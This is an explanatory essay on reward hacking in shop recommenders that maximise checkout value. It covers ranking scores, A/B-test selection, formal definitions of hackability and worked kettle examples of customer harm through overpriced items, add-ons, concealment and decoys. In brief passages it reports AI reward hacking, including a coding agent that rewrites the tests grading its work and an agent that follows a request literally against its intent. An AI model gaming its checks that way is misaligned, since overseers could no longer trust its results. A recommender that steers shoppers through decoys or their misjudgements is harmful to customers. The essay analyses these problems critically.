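# Reward hacking in recommender systems that maximise checkout value

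## What does a shop's recommender optimise?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees. Online shops use them on the home page, on product pages, in the cart and in marketing emails. Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, reduce all recommenders to a function that takes a user, an item and past interactions and returns a number. The shop sorts its items by that number and shows the top of the list.

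The shop chooses what the number stands for. It can be the chance that the shopper clicks or buys, or the money that the shop expects to take. A shop can also judge the whole system by checkout value, the money a customer pays in one order (also called basket value or order value). All of these are easy to measure. It is much harder to measure what the customer wanted from the purchase and whether they got it, so shops usually use the easy number instead. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of the goal it should serve.

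### From the catalogue to the ranked list

Suppose a shopper needs a kettle and opens the kitchen section of a large shop's site. The page has room for ten of the catalogue's many thousands of products. Running a detailed model on every product would take too long, so the recommender first uses fast rules to cut the catalogue to a few hundred candidates. These rules select items in the same category, items that similar customers bought, bestsellers and items in stock.

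A model then estimates how this shopper will respond to each candidate. It learns from a large table with a row for every customer and a column for every item, where a cell holds a 1 if the customer clicked or bought the item and a 0 otherwise. The model predicts what belongs in the cells with no recorded click or purchase. One well-known method, matrix factorisation, learns a short list of numbers for each customer and each item, and combines the two lists to estimate the customer's interest in the item. *Economic Recommender Systems* (De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach, 2023), a systematic review of 135 papers, notes that this work generally assumes that the items people bought were relevant to them, and perhaps satisfied them. The table therefore records a 1 for a kettle the customer bought, even if it leaked after a week.

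Clicks and purchases call for different models. Heymann, Vasile and Rohde (2024), researchers at the advertising company Criteo, give three reasons in *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems*. A high price discourages people from buying but not from clicking. Budgets are finite, so a shopper who buys one kettle is unlikely to buy a second, but may click on six. And people can only click on recommendations that the site displays, while they would make many purchases whatever it recommended.

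The system next turns the estimates into a score. Four scores are common, or easy to build from what the shop already knows:

- click score = P(click)
- purchase score = P(purchase)
- revenue score = P(purchase) × price
- margin score = P(purchase) × (price − cost)

P(click) is the estimated probability that the shopper clicks on the item if the shop displays it, and P(purchase) is the estimated probability that the shopper buys it. The revenue score is how much money the shop can expect to take, on average, each time it displays the item, and the margin score is how much of that money it can expect to keep.

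In an invented example, a shop stocks two kettles. The plain one sells for £20 and costs the shop £14, and the copper one sells for £60 and costs the shop £48.

| Score | Plain kettle | Copper kettle | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(click) | 0.10 | 0.15 | Copper |
| P(purchase) | 0.05 | 0.02 | Plain |
| P(purchase) × price | £1.00 | £1.20 | Copper |
| P(purchase) × (price − cost) | £0.30 | £0.24 | Plain |

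The order of the two kettles flips with every row, although the kettles and the shopper stay the same. The copper kettle gets more clicks because people can look at it without paying. Over a thousand displays, 50 people buy the plain kettle and 20 buy the copper one, but those 20 spend £1,200 while the 50 spend £1,000, so a shop that ranks by revenue puts the copper kettle first. None of the four scores measures how well either kettle boils water, or whether the people who paid £60 would have been just as content with the cheaper one. The purchase score comes closest, but only to the extent that people buy what suits them.

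Before the page loads, the shop may still rearrange the list. Abdollahpouri and colleagues write that commercial systems often have a separate set of "business rules" for mixing in products that are more profitable or on sale. The shopper then sees ten kettles and clicks, buys or leaves, and the shop adds the response to the table.

### Training and testing

Two loops push such a system towards its metric, and the first is training. Two terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from feedback on its own actions, help describe it. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses what to show in each situation, and the reward is the number that training increases. In the kettle example, the policy is the whole chain from candidates to ranked list, and under the revenue score the reward is money taken. Many recommenders do not use reinforcement learning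 in the strict sense. Engineers instead fit a model to past data and multiply its output by a price. The terms still apply because the whole chain picks whatever has the highest expected reward.

Kohavi (2012), who directed data mining and personalisation at Amazon in 2003, described an early example from Amazon's home page in a talk at a conference on recommender systems. The page automatically ran real-time experiments on the offers in its slots and promoted those with the highest value. A credit-card offer kept winning the top slot. Very few people clicked on it, but it was so profitable that its expected value was higher than that of any other offer on the page. This looked wrong to Kohavi's team, who moved the offer to the shopping cart, where people already intended to buy. By his account, it did well there for both Amazon and its users.

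The second loop runs through the company, which uses A/B tests to choose between versions of its site. An A/B test is a randomised experiment that shows different versions to different users and compares a metric. For example, half the visitors might get the current ranking and half a new one. Because visitors are assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. The metric used to pick the winner is called the overall evaluation criterion, and it need not be money. The textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation* gives the example of the number of days on which a user is active.

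Each test changes little, but large sites run many of them. In 2012, according to Kohavi, Microsoft's search engine Bing was running more than 50 experiments at once, and each visit was included in about ten. Roughly a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved results, a third made no significant difference and a third did harm. If a company keeps only the first third, year after year, selection shapes its site towards the metric, whatever the designers thought of their ideas.

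Selection of this kind also keeps bad changes if they raise the metric. Kohavi's best example comes from Bing, at a time when search engines' long-term goals were query share and revenue. A bug in one experiment made the search results very poor. Distinct queries rose by more than 10% and revenue by more than 30%, because people who had not found what they wanted searched again, and the advertisements looked more relevant beside the bad results.

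His remedy was to take the metric apart:

queries per month = queries per session × sessions per user × users per month

Growth in queries per session is a bad sign, because people who find their answer quickly need fewer queries. The experiment gives each version about the same number of users, so that factor stays steady. The remaining factor, sessions per user, measures how often people come back, and Kohavi concluded that the overall evaluation criterion should include it.

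A programming error made Bing's results worse, and a company that followed its two headline metrics would have kept the error. No model involved had goals of its own or had been trained to make the results worse. So a model can learn reward hacking, which roughly means raising a proxy objective in a way that lowers the intended goal, during training, but a company can also select it in testing without any model having learned it. A jump of 30% invites suspicion, and Kohavi advised his audience to look for the flaw in any result that seemed amazing. But a fault that raised revenue by 1% would probably have passed for an ordinary success.

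### Sweets at the till

Recommendations in the shopping cart began at Amazon as a prototype that its developer was ordered to abandon. *A/B Testing*, a chapter of O'Reilly's *Creating a Data-Driven Organization*, dates the idea to 1998 and credits it to Greg Linden, an early Amazon engineer. Linden (2006) later described his reasoning on his blog. Supermarkets put sweets in the checkout lanes and hardware stores put small tools near the register, and he thought an online shop could go further by choosing items to match each customer's cart. A customer buying health food would see organic dark chocolate, and one buying steaks and soda would see small bags of crisps.

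Linden added recommendations to the cart page on a test site and showed it to colleagues. Most liked it, but a senior vice-president of marketing strongly objected that the suggestions might distract people from checking out. The worry was reasonable, since online customers abandon their carts far more readily than people standing at a till. Linden was forbidden to continue the project, but he prepared an online test anyway. The vice-president was angry, but even top executives at Amazon found it hard to block a test. The version with recommendations won by such a wide margin that not having it "was costing Amazon a noticeable chunk of change", Linden wrote, and the company launched it with some urgency. He gives no sales figure. In November 2001 the US patent office granted Amazon a patent on the method, *Use of electronic shopping carts to generate personal recommendations*, which lists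 Jacobi, Benson and Linden as the inventors.

Both sides of the quarrel were arguing about the same product of two numbers:

revenue per visitor = share of visitors who order × average order value

Suppose that 30 of a shop's 1,000 visitors place an order and spend £50 each, for £1,500 in revenue. Cart recommendations then raise the average order to £60. If they also distract three customers from ordering, revenue rises to £1,620 and Linden is right. If they distract six, revenue falls to £1,440 and the vice-president is right, even though the average order is still a fifth larger. A shop that used average order value as its overall evaluation criterion would count both cases as successes, but if it used revenue per visitor, it would detect the loss in the second.

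That dispute was about sales, so a sales test was a good way to settle it. In his account, Linden mentions no measurement of whether customers were glad of the extra item. Some must have been, since a person who orders a torch may well have forgotten the batteries. But shops put sweets by the till to sell people something they did not come in for, and Linden himself called the items he wanted to recommend "impulse buys".

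Amazon has continued to experiment at this point in the visit. *Amazon Tests New Way to Get You To Spend More*, an undated trade-press report from Cord Cutters News, describes a pop-up of past purchases that some desktop users saw on the way to their cart. For months before that, the site had asked "Need anything else?" on the same page. The report cites unnamed analysts who thought the aim was to raise average order value. Amazon had not said how widely it was running the test.

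### Value-aware recommenders

A value-aware recommender takes price, profit or other business value into account when it ranks items. Which kind of value it uses depends on how the company earns money. De Biasio and colleagues give three examples. Walmart earns money from transactions, so it may want to steer customers towards more profitable items. YouTube earns money from advertising and may want clicks. Netflix earns money from subscriptions and may want engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks and watch time.

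Their review concentrates on systems that use price and profit information to raise profitability directly, and it divides the methods by whether they start from the customer's interests or the organisation's. Customer-oriented methods aim to raise profit by matching customers with products better. They learn what price range a person is comfortable with, or that someone who has just bought a computer will not need another soon, while someone who buys dog food will. Organisation-oriented methods push customers towards whatever improves the company's figures. One of them discounts a camera to sell a lens at full price. The review acknowledges that organisation-oriented algorithms may not recommend what is best for users.

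A designer can build the business value into the model during training, or leave the model alone and re-rank its output. Re-ranking is the easier of the two to follow, and its simplest form is the margin score from the kettle table. Because that score can lift items that hardly anyone wants, several of the papers in the review add a floor: the system ranks by profit, but only among items whose estimated purchase probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.03 the copper kettle would drop out, however much the shop earned on each one. Others blend the two aims with a weight δ between 0 and 1:

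score = δ × estimated interest + (1 − δ) × profit

The parameter δ sets the balance between the customer's interest and profit, so that the system ignores profit at δ = 1 and the customer's interest at δ = 0. Sponsored recommendations work similarly, with the advertising fee in place of profit and sometimes a cap on the number of sponsored items per list.

It is hard to say how much of this runs in real shops, because the review left out industry products. Some of the results also rest on thin evidence. One of the earliest proposals to weight purchase probability by profit reportedly raised profits without much loss of relevance, but the test used a synthetic dataset drawn from grocery transactions. Its developers warned that customers who noticed the bias towards profitable products might leave. Heymann and colleagues observe that most recommenders which optimise a reward do not measure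 it in money, probably because clicks are the earliest and most plentiful feedback.

Their own proposal keeps the familiar formula, purchase probability times the value of a sale, but lets the designer choose how to define that value. Setting it to 1 maximises the number of sales, and setting it to the price maximises revenue. It can also be the shopper's gain (which they define as the most the shopper would have paid minus the price) or the sum of that gain and the seller's revenue. They could test this only on simulated shoppers, because real sales data do not show how much a person would have been willing to pay. They argue that whoever designs a shop's recommender first needs to state whether it works for the buyer or for the seller.

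## When does maximising checkout value count as reward hacking?

Raising checkout value counts as reward hacking only if the intended goal suffers. Higher sales alone do not show this, because a recommender can increase them by finding people things they like or by selling them things they regret. Computer scientists have formally defined what it means for one goal to fall as another rises. They agree less about whose goal a recommender should serve, and this causes most of the disagreement about recommenders in shops.

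### The formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. It compares two reward functions, which are two ways of scoring what a system does. Write J₁(π) for the proxy reward that a policy π can expect to earn over time, and J₂(π) for the true reward it can expect. The two rewards are hackable if there is some pair of policies, π and π′, for which

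J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

With checkout value as the proxy, the shop could switch from policy π to policy π′ and take more money but lower the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and the shop can increase the proxy as much as it wants without lowering the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, all equally important to the owner. Rewarding it only for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because a choice of rooms that earns more reward is never worth less to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both of the other rooms, even though those two together matter more to the owner. Roughly, a designer can safely leave things out of a reward if together they matter no more than any one of the things left in. Checkout value leaves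 out whether the product works and whether the customer needed it, which together matter a lot.

The robot either cleans a room or does not, whereas a stochastic policy chooses at random with set probabilities, as when a shop randomly gives half its visitors one ranking and half another. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same score, or the two are equivalent, meaning they put all policies in the same order. Maximising one of two equivalent rewards also maximises the other.

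This is because a shop can blend two policies, and the blend's scores are averages of the two policies' scores. Suppose checkout value and the customer's benefit never conflict, so one policy is best by both measures and another is worst by both. The figures below are invented.

| Policy | Money per visitor | Benefit to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Best by both measures | £2.00 | £1.00 |
| Worst by both measures | £1.00 | £0.00 |
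| Some other ranking | £1.70 | £0.40 |
| Best for 55% of visitors, worst for 45% | £1.55 | £0.55 |

If the shop moves from the blend to the other ranking, it gains 15p per visitor and the customer loses 15p, so the two rewards conflict. The other ranking is 70% of the way from worst to best on money, but only 40% of the way on customer benefit. Whenever those two percentages differ, a blend whose percentage falls between them produces a conflict. The rewards avoid conflict only if every policy has the same percentage on both, in which case they are equivalent.

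The result still holds if the shop considers only policies whose proxy reward is close to the maximum, so it doesn't depend on the shop knowingly giving its worst ranking to 45% of its visitors, which no shop would do. Blends of policies are also common, since a shop runs one during every A/B test.

The theorem applies to any proxy, so it does not single out checkout value. Star ratings, return rates and repeat visits are also hackable unless they order every policy exactly as the true goal does. The definition counts any fall in the true goal, however small, even under policies that no training process would ever find. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict and warn that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also found that for a finite set of policies, such as a short list of fixed page designs, some useful proxy is always unhackable, although it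 may not be checkout value.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a test closer to the everyday meaning of reward hacking. They start from a base policy, a reference for ordinary behaviour before anyone optimises the proxy. A measure qualifies as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers, and the designer rewards average speed to shorten commutes. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving, but when a system trains on speed alone, the correlation breaks down and commutes become longer than they were at the start.

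For a shop, the base policy might be a list of bestsellers. Suppose customers who spend more from that list are generally happier with their purchases, which makes checkout value a reasonable proxy. A recommender trained on checkout value hacks its reward if it leaves customers less happy than the bestseller list did. If it leaves them slightly happier, but less happy than they could have been, it is mediocre, but it isn't hacking its reward. This seems the more useful test for a real shop, because it requires a loss and specifies the baseline for measuring it.

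*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reward hacking in language models, proposes the Proxy Compression Hypothesis to explain why the problem grows as systems improve. What people want has many features, and a reward compresses them into one number, so very different outcomes can get the same score. Checkout value, for example, is the same for a £60 order whether the customer treasures it or throws it away. Training optimises for high scores, and the easiest way to get them is often through outcomes with little real value. Over time, the system and whatever evaluates it also adapt to each other, which can make the blind spots in the evaluation permanent.

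Wang and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also grade hacks by what the system exploits, from mild cases, such as a chatbot that pads its answers because raters tend to prefer long ones, to severe cases, such as a coding agent that rewrites the tests that grade its work. A ranking model that learns which photographs sell, whatever the product is like, would be a mild case. The survey does not cover shops, so applying it to them is an analogy, but at least compression is easy to apply because a checkout records little except money.

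### Whose goal is the true one?

These definitions take the true reward as given, and J₂ in the inequality can be either the shop's goal or the customer's. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two problems that people often confuse. Direct alignment concerns whether an AI system pursues its operator's goals. Social alignment concerns whether the system's goals take into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

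Suppose a shop's owners want satisfied customers who keep coming back. They use checkout value as a stand-in because they can measure it within minutes, while loyalty takes years to show. If their recommender raises the average order by selling people things they regret, it defeats the owners' purpose in choosing that measure. This is reward hacking in the strict sense and a failure of direct alignment. The owners would want to know about it and have a reason to fix it, as Kohavi's team at Amazon did when they moved the credit-card offer that kept appearing in the top slot.

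If the owners want the money, a recommender that shows the same items to the same customers and leaves them just as badly off is doing what the owners built it to do. The problem is then a conflict of interest between the shop and its customers. Korinek and Balwit give the example of Mark, who builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, finds that it sharply increases political polarisation and does not change course. They class this as a failure of social alignment, because the system achieved its assigned goal but harmed others.

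The remedy depends on whether the failure is one of direct or social alignment. Korinek and Balwit look to more robust implementation for direct failures, and to laws, social norms and other forms of governance for social ones. A better metric would help owners who want loyal customers, but it wouldn't help the customers of a shop that wants only the money, because that shop has no reason to adopt it.

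It is hard to tell the two shops apart from outside. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) report in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that direct optimisation for revenue or profit is best developed in online shopping, but an outsider cannot tell from the metric alone what the owners want it for. The owners' reaction to bad news is better evidence. In their discussion of direct alignment, Korinek and Balwit return to the example of Mark, who has the same model and the same aim but this time is dismayed by what he finds. Even this evidence can be unclear in a real company, because the customer service team may be dismayed by news that delights the finance team.

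Sellers can also game a ranking from outside. If they notice that longer descriptions rise in the results, they will write longer descriptions, while the shop's own system carries on as before. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated this process with a language model as the ranker. They used product descriptions and shopping queries for retail, plus documents from five other fields such as books and news. Each of the 20 rounds had three main steps:

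1. The ranker put the five to ten documents for each query in order.
2. A statistical model picked out the five features, from a list of 25, that best separated the top tenth of documents from the rest. Word count and number of paragraphs were on the list.
3. A second language model rewrote some of the losing documents to resemble the winners on those features, under instructions to keep the facts unchanged. Each loser had about a 29% chance of a rewrite.

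Every five rounds, a third model scored all the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between a document's quality and its resemblance to the winners, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation fell in all six fields. In retail it fell from 0.110 to 0.063, while average quality rose slightly, from 3.51 to 3.62. The features that earned a product description a high rank had become a poorer guide to its quality.

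In a comparison run, the rewriting targeted random features and the retail correlation hardly changed (0.096 to 0.097), which suggests that the ranking incentive caused the drop in the main run. But the retail effect is small and uneven. In the main run, the correlation started weak, fell to 0.008 by the fifth round and then partly recovered. The simulation also included no purchases and never retrained the ranker.

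Gao and colleagues distinguish their study from most research on reward hacking, which concerns a model that optimises its own policy against a proxy. In their study, outside agents change the inputs to a fixed evaluator. Goodhart's law covers both, but a shop with the second problem needs to police its listings or make its ranking harder to game, whatever goal it set for its own recommender.

### The dispute over the label

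Some researchers would count a loss to the customer as an alignment failure even if the shop got what it wanted. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) start from the principal, the party on whose behalf an AI system acts, and define the recommender alignment problem as aligning recommendations with "the goals of users, system designers, and society as a whole". On that view the customer is one of the system's principals, and a recommender that sells at the customer's expense fails someone it ought to serve. Skalse and colleagues also write about aligning AI systems with their users' intentions, and list content recommendation among the applications where failure could be catastrophic.

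*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) goes further and applies the term to an AI agent that literally satisfies a user's request but violates the intention behind it. The true reward is what the user has in mind, and the proxy is the typed request, which always leaves something out. This fits a shopper who types a query better than one who opens the home page without requesting anything. But shops present their lists as advice, under headings such as "recommended for you", and customers cannot see the score used to choose the items, so it seems fair to judge a list by the purpose the shop gives for it.

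Most definitions nevertheless refer to the designer. Wang and colleagues define the true objective as what developers actually want, and Laidlaw and colleagues tie it to the designer's intent. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as exposing a mismatch between the written objective and the behaviour the designers intended. This usage makes the term useful for diagnosis, because an engineer who hears that a recommender is hacking its reward will look for a gap between the metric and what the company wants. If the company wants the money, there is no gap, and calling the behaviour reward hacking misrepresents a business decision as a software fault.

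It would also be odd to call every trade-off between groups reward hacking. *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate* (2022) points out that a system which trades off the competing goals of several groups cannot align fully with any one of them. For instance, a marketplace might deliberately show buyers a slightly worse item now and then to give new sellers some exposure.

The narrow usage has a drawback too, because a company can avoid the accusation of reward hacking by stating a narrow goal. If a shop says it only ever wanted revenue, its recommender can never count as hacking a revenue reward, however badly the customers fare.

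Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a relation between two rewards, so one can show that checkout value is hackable with respect to customers' welfare without knowing what the shop's owners wanted. The further claim that the system has failed the shop requires evidence about the owners' intentions.

### Four readings of the customer's goals

Anyone who uses the customer's goals as the true reward has to define them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes between following a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A customer's goals in a purchase could similarly be defined as the choice they made, the goal they would have stated beforehand, their judgement in hindsight, or their welfare.

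Suppose Maria wants to take up running and plans to spend at most £60 on shoes. She finds a pair for £60, and in the cart the shop recommends a £90 running watch. She buys both. Six months later she loves the watch and would buy it again. But she put it on a credit card that she is slow to pay off, and she has never added up the interest and late fees, which come to more than the watch has been worth to her.

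| Reading | Evidence | Did the recommendation serve Maria? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice made | She paid for the watch | Yes |
| Goal stated beforehand | Shoes, for at most £60 | No |
| Judgement in hindsight | She would buy the watch again | Yes |
| Welfare | The debt cost her more than she gained | No |

The checkout value is £150 on every reading. Economists have often trusted what people choose over what they say they want. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, gives the example of people who say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger at every meal. Respecting Maria's choice also means the shop doesn't have to decide what is good for her. However, if every purchase proves that the customer wanted the item, no recommender can sell anyone the wrong thing. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists the usual objections: preferences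 can be misinformed or harmful, and people adapt them to their circumstances.

A customer's original goal is easy to check if they typed a query or set a price limit. But recommenders are also meant to show people things they did not know to ask for, and Maria may never have heard of running watches. A departure from her plan is a reason to look more closely, but it may be an improvement.

Judging a purchase in hindsight allows for that. Stray and colleagues (2021) cite arguments from several fields that informed, deliberate and perhaps retrospective judgements are better than immediate ones. They note that many people report watching more television than they endorse afterwards. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon say recommenders should serve what users would want with more information and more time to deliberate. This standard is more demanding than asking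 Maria what she thinks now, since she has never added up the interest.

The watch may also have changed Maria's tastes. Ashton and Franklin (2022) discuss preferences about one's own preferences, such as enjoying a film while wishing one did not. They argue that a recommender can change a person's tastes in ways the person welcomes, and that only these higher-level preferences separate a welcome change from an unwelcome one. Maria might be delighted that she now cares about her running times, or she might enjoy the watch and wish she had never started checking it.

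A welfare standard covers harms that the customer never notices, but someone else then has to assess them. Stray and colleagues (2022) ask whether a platform that can infer that a user has an eating disorder should withhold the dieting videos the user wants to see. A shop that wanted to protect Maria from the watch would face a similar problem, and it would need information about her debts that few customers would want a shop to have.

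None of the four is reliable alone, so a failure is clearest when several of them indicate it. If Maria bought the watch without planning to, regretted it within a week and paid interest on it for a year, the sale itself would be the only evidence that the recommendation was good.

### Can anyone measure it?

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender commented on Vendrov and Nixon's essay that they did not know what it meant for a recommender to be aligned with its users, and asked how anyone would measure it. The engineer argued that Netflix's system was already aligned in a basic sense, because people would rather have its recommendations than a random selection, and that without a measure a team could not tell whether it was improving on that.

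Asking users did not seem to help much. Only a small fraction of them rated anything, and people who said they liked uplifting documentaries then watched reality shows about crime. The engineer wondered whether, if Netflix followed the stated preferences and more people cancelled, their true preference might be not to subscribe at all.

Another reader disagreed that users were sure to prefer the recommendations to random ones. This reader had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more time on the site than intended, and proposed as a minimum standard that a recommender is aligned if the user is better off because it exists. That is close to Laidlaw and colleagues' test, with no recommender as the base policy. A shop could run the comparison by switching recommendations off for some visitors, but it would still have to define "better off" and find a way to measure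 it.

The objection is therefore strongest against claims that a particular recommender has hacked its reward, because such claims need evidence that the true reward fell. It is weaker against the definition, since two goals can conflict even if nobody has measured both.

Shops may also be better placed than Netflix to find such evidence. Stray and colleagues concede in their 2021 paper that many problems with recommenders ease when users express their intent more clearly, as they do on e-commerce sites. Vendrov and Nixon treat shopping sites as a less central example for much the same reason. Unlike someone watching whatever plays next, a customer who searches for running shoes under £60 leaves a record of her goal, though the search doesn't show whether she wanted a watch.

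## How can a larger basket leave the customer worse off?

Consumer surplus is the value a customer gets from using a purchase, minus the price they paid. Checkout value measures only the price. It rises when a shop finds people something more valuable, but it also rises when people pay more for something that is no more useful to them.

### Two kettles and a warranty

Suppose a shop has one free slot on its page and two kettles it could show there. Kettle A costs £30 and is worth £50 to a customer in use, and half the shoppers who see it buy it. Kettle B costs £80 and is worth £70, but it looks better than it is, and 35% of the shoppers who see it buy it.

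| | Kettle A | Kettle B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £30 | £80 |
| Worth in use | £50 | £70 |
| Surplus per buyer | +£20 | −£10 |
| P(purchase) | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Expected checkout value per display | £15 | £28 |
| Expected consumer surplus per display | +£10 | −£3.50 |

A shop that ranks by purchase probability shows A, and one that ranks by checkout value shows B. Over a thousand displays, B brings in £28,000 and A brings in £15,000. B's buyers lose £3,500 in total, whereas A's buyers would have gained £10,000. Showing B instead of A therefore leaves customers £13,500 worse off, which is more than the extra £13,000 in sales, even before the shop pays its supplier.

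Kettle B is the better of the two kettles, and a reviewer who ignored price would recommend it. But it costs £50 more and is worth only £20 more to the customer.

Now suppose the shop shows A and offers a £12 warranty in the cart. The warranty is worth £3, because few kettles fail and few owners claim, and 40% of A's buyers take it. For each display of the kettle:

- change in checkout value = 0.50 × 0.40 × £12 = +£2.40
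- change in consumer surplus = 0.50 × 0.40 × (£3 − £12) = −£1.80

A customer who takes the warranty loses £9 on it but still gains £11 on the order overall. If the shop asked these customers whether they were happy with their order, most would probably say yes. The warranty does less harm than Kettle B, but the harm is harder to detect.

### Four mechanisms

The example combines several mechanisms that can also occur separately. Steering people to more expensive items can leave them worse off even if they judge every product correctly. Suppose a third kettle, C, costs £80 and is worth £85, and shoppers judge its value correctly, so 25% of them buy it. Its expected checkout value is £20 and its expected surplus is £1.25. Nobody who buys C regrets it, but a shop that shows C instead of A takes, on average, £5 more per display and leaves its customers £8.75 worse off.

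Heymann and colleagues measured this kind of loss in a simulation. In one run, with 1,000 shoppers and 100 products, the recommender showed each shopper a single item, which they bought if it was worth more to them than its price. Ranking by revenue brought in 7.06 per shopper and left buyers with an average gain of 4.37. Ranking by the shopper's gain lowered revenue to 4.08 and raised the average gain to 6.59. Ranking by the number of sales did about as well for buyers (6.68), so purchase probability is a decent proxy for their gain when shoppers judge products accurately.

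Heymann and colleagues also tested a cruder model that learned shoppers' preferences without using prices. The choice of goal hardly mattered for that model. Shoppers gained 6.08 when it ranked by revenue and 5.73 when it ranked by their gain. Only the more accurate model could raise revenue in a way that greatly reduced shoppers' gain.

A customer can also lose money on an unneeded add-on, even after choosing the right kettle. Suppose the shop could use the cart slot to offer a £5 descaler instead of the warranty. The descaler is worth £9 to its buyers, and 60% of A's buyers would take it. Per kettle sold, it brings in £3.00 and adds £2.40 to consumer surplus, while the warranty brings in £4.80 and reduces consumer surplus by £3.60. A shop that chooses the add-on by expected checkout value therefore offers the warranty.

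A shop can also hide the cheaper match. Suppose the page has room for both kettles and, when it shows both, 35% of shoppers buy A and 15% buy B. Checkout value is £22.50 per visitor and consumer surplus is £5.50. If the shop removes A, some of the people who would have bought it buy B instead and others leave. Checkout value rises to £28 and surplus falls to −£3.50, even though the shop hasn't changed any prices or said anything false about B. Economists have theories of why intermediaries divert people's search in this way, and the ticket marketplace StubHub tested a related form of concealment with its fees.

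In the fourth mechanism, the recommender selects items whose worth shoppers overestimate. Kettle B sells only because of this, since nobody who knew that the kettle was worth £70 to them would pay £80 for it. The measure that Heymann and colleagues used does not capture this loss, because it relies on what buyers were willing to pay. Everyone who bought B was willing to pay at least £80, so by that measure none of them lost anything.

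### Why harder optimisation makes overestimation worse

This mechanism works even if shoppers judge the catalogue correctly on average, overrating some kettles and underrating others. The shop sees only what they buy, so it can't tell whether a kettle sells well because it is good or because its photograph flatters it. When the shop picks the top seller, it tends to pick a kettle that is both good and overrated.

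Another invented example shows how the effect grows. Kettles are worth £60 in use on average, with a standard deviation of £8. Shoppers' errors average zero, with a standard deviation of £6. Both follow a bell curve, and the errors are unrelated to the true worth. Each manufacturer prices its kettle £5 below what shoppers think it is worth, so that every kettle looks like an equally good bargain and sells equally often. Ranking by checkout value then puts the dearest kettle first, and this is also the one that looks most valuable. For a kettle with a given apparent worth, the average error is

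expected overestimate = 6² ÷ (6² + 8²) × (apparent worth − £60)

The fraction is 0.36, so error accounts for a little over a third of a kettle's apparent advantage over the average. The more kettles the shop can choose from, the better the top one looks.

| Kettles to choose from | Price of the top-ranked kettle | Expected overestimate | Expected surplus per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £55 | £0 | +£5.00 |
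| 10 | £70 | £5.50 | −£0.50 |
| 100 | £80 | £9.00 | −£4.00 |
| 1,000 | £87 | £11.70 | −£6.70 |

The top kettle out of 1,000 is worth about £81 in use, so a wider search finds better kettles. Customers still lose because the price depends on how good a kettle appears, which rises faster than how good it is. If every kettle cost £55, the same search would leave customers better off, though by less than they expected.

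A recommender can optimise harder by choosing from a longer list. If it is personalised, it can also learn which shoppers overrate which kettles, and show each person the ones they overrate most. Returns and reviews help counter this because they come from people who have used the product, but they cover only the faults that customers notice and bother to report. Someone who paid £80 for a kettle worth £70 may never realise they overpaid.

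### Decoys

In the examples so far, shoppers judge each kettle separately. Heymann and colleagues make a similar assumption, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives: if shoppers are twice as likely to choose one kettle as another, adding a third to the page does not change that ratio. They acknowledge that the assumption may not hold.

Decoys can lead customers to spend more and end up worse off. A decoy resembles another option but is worse in every respect, which makes the other option look good. Few people would buy a £95 kettle that holds less water than a cheaper, similar-looking one, but the cheaper kettle may seem a bargain beside it. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, treat this as an example of bounded rationality, which means people try to choose well but have limited memory and time.

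In the worked example, a simulated traveller compares transport options by travel time and price. The traveller is modelled as feeling regret for each way an option is worse than another on the list, whether slower or more expensive.

| Option | Time | Price | Regret without the decoy | Regret with the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and cheap | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fast and dear | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
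| Decoy | 1.0 | 0.4 | – | 1.3 |

Without the decoy, the fast option causes less regret than the slow one. The decoy is slower and more expensive than the slow option, so it doesn't make the traveller regret choosing the slow option any more. But the decoy is 0.4 cheaper than the fast option, which adds 0.4 to the regret of choosing the fast option, so the slow option now causes less regret.

Zhu and colleagues then compared two lists. One put the traveller's favourite, the fast option, at the top. The other put the slow option and its decoy first and the favourite last. The second list raised the average click probability from 0.256 to 0.264 and cut the favourite's share of clicks from 50% to 24%. Most of the drop in share came from position, since the simulated traveller looks at the third place only 60% of the time. In a comparison list without a decoy, moving the favourite from first place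 to last cut its share by about as much but left total clicks unchanged, so placing the favourite last increased clicks only when the decoy was present.

A second experiment used a model of user behaviour fitted to recorded clicks. The experiment covered 35,000 queries with ten documents each, and showed a random five at a time. One strategy ordered the five by how much the user liked each when it appeared alone. The other tried every possible order and picked the one with the most expected clicks. Compared with the first strategy, the second raised the click rate from 19.6% to 23.2%, but the share of clicks that went to favourites fell from 84% to 55%.

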